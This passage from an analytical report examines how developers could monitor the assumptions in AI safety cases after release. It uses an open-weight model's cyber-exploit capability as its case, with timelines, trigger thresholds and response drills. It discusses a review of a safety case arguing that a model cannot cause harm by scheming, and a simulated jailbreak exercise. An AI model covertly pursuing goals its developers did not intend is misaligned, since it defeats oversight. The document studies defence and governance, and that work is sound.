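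This success depends on the choice of reference. The newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0% in Z.ai's own comparison. With that score as the reference, the trigger would have been 62.4%, and GLM-5.3 would not have reached it. The 80% figure also benefits from hindsight, since a developer writing the table in April would have had less information to base it on.

| Date | Signal | Time until GLM-5.3's weights were public | What the restricted model's developer could still do |
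|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | AISI publishes a lag of 4 to 7 months | About six weeks | Speed up repairs, arrange early tests with open-weight developers |
| 7 August | Earliest date for a match, according to that lag | About three weeks | Finish the most urgent repairs, prepare warnings |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | About two weeks | Warn defenders, ask Z.ai for access or a longer delay |
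| End of August | Z.ai releases the weights | None | Give more defenders access, urge users to install updates, revise the safety case |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes independent results | About three weeks too late | Confirm the revision, plan for the next release |

AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, implied a match between 7 August and 7 November, if one came at all. Even so, this forecast was the only one of these signals that left more than a few weeks for repairs.

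The announcement gave about two weeks' warning, roughly the average time open-source projects had needed to patch a serious flaw. A flaw reported on 14 August would therefore typically have been patched around the day the weights came out, leaving users no time to install the patch. Two weeks was enough to finish patches already under way and tell defenders which updates to install first.

A trigger based on independent tests of the released model would have come too late to affect the release. But testing can be faster. AISI and CAISI published a narrow assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and they could have completed a similar test of GLM-5.3 during Z.ai's delay if they had had access. Only Z.ai could then have postponed the release. For this assumption, the open-weight developer needs its own trigger even more than the closed model's developer does.

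The defences row might have given Anthropic a warning it could act on. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, so the 90-day period for all of them ended by 20 August. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes on 8 September. Even if all 202 were for flaws among the 530, only 38% had been repaired. The ledger is probably incomplete, so the true share may have been higher. But the slow pace of repairs was visible before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Anthropic could have paid maintainers without anyone else's permission.

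The other rows would have helped less. The published cost of an attack fell from about $2,000 (on Windows, with Mythos Preview, in June) to about $1,000 (on Firefox, with GLM-5.3, in the autumn), but the targets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, and the second came after GLM-5.3's release. The derivatives row could not have changed until GLM-5.3's weights were out.

### False alarms and the cost of monitoring

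A lower threshold would have given more warning. If the first trigger had been set at 50% of Mythos Preview's score, Kimi K3's score of 32% would have set it off on 23 July, about five weeks before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Kimi K3 never produced a complete exploit, so this would have been a false alarm about that model. But a developer that responded by speeding up repairs would have been better prepared for the next model.

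A developer can tolerate more false alarms when the response costs less. Suppose extra help for maintainers costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of damage when the alarm is correct. The help is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 20 is correct. Withdrawing a model from all its users costs much more and should require stronger evidence. A developer could set a low trigger for cheap responses, such as new tests, and a higher one for expensive responses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

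Watching the indicators takes fairly little work when public institutes already publish the figures, but revising the argument takes more. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people, each working about a day a week for three months, reviewed a single public safety case. That is about four months of work for one person. A team would have needed about eight people working full time to do the same in Z.ai's two weeks.

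Automation could reduce the cost, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles: too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically when a system's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues list the tracking of assumptions as an open question in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They argue that progress will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models.

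### Developers' incentives

A developer can avoid inconvenient updates to a safety case by setting the triggers too high or leaving them vague. Stelling and colleagues commend Google DeepMind for allowing updates to its safety cases after release, but they ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary. The company's framework says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Goemans and colleagues warn of a similar problem with tests, where commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

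The external review examined Google DeepMind's safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers wanted the case to include an explanation of what behaviour would make it invalid. They considered this especially important because some of the abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so Google DeepMind was likely to be improving them. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

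A trigger can also serve the developer's commercial interests. When a rival's open-weight model reaches 80% of the restricted model's score, the developer could argue that the restriction is now pointless and start selling its model to everyone. The illustrative table allows wider access only for defenders. The company could still change its mind, but if the table were public, it would have to do so openly. Having an outside institute decide when the trigger has been reached would help for the same reason.

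### Objections from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins et al. warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

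They also criticise Goemans and colleagues for supporting the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. This matters in practice because evidence that a company has a monitoring plan does not show that the plan will work in time. An argument would have to compare how quickly the company would notice a new danger with how quickly the harm would follow. For GLM-5.3, that would have meant comparing weeks of independent testing with exploits that took less than two days to build.

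A table of monitored assumptions addresses part of this criticism because it extends the safety case beyond release, but it does not cover earlier decisions. A safety case, as engineers use the term, would have required Z.ai to consider before training, while it could still choose different tasks, whether GLM-5.3 might become better at exploiting flaws than the company intended.

The engineering tradition also has weaknesses. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that they work as a way of regulating. Industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. The official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. A monitoring table could become paperwork too if staff fill it in every month but nobody has the authority to act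 on it.

### Exercises for unforeseen changes

Indicators can only track assumptions that someone has listed. For example, the tools row in the illustrative table would have missed OpenClaw, because OpenClaw gave models new access without raising their scores on hacking tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly where a model's capabilities depend on its tools and on the systems people connect it to. It also says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

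In a scenario exercise, participants start by imagining a harmful outcome or a sudden change, then work out how it could happen and what they would do. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case used this approach to brainstorm routes to severe harm. The case assumed that to cause such harm, an AI system would need to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any covert action. Further tests of the model's stealth would not have exposed this flawed assumption.

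Exercises can also test the response. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes a simple version, a simulated jailbreak that tests whether a month is enough time to respond when every safeguard fails at once. The paper also recommends that developers practise their response through drills before release.

An exercise gives no warning that the imagined event is about to happen, and it covers only what the participants can imagine. The evidence for exercises with AI models is thin, because the simulation used made-up parameters and the drills are only a recommendation. Exercises are most useful for finding missing rows in a monitoring table and responses that would take too long. Monitoring and exercises can be combined by repeating the exercise whenever an indicator moves unexpectedly.

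In June 2026, a developer in Anthropic's position could usefully have run an exercise in which a rival announced that it would release a comparable open-weight model in two weeks. Staff would have had to decide which flaws to report first, who would call the maintainers and which defenders should get access. From the patching times Anthropic reported in May, they would have seen that repairs started after the announcement would reach most users too late.
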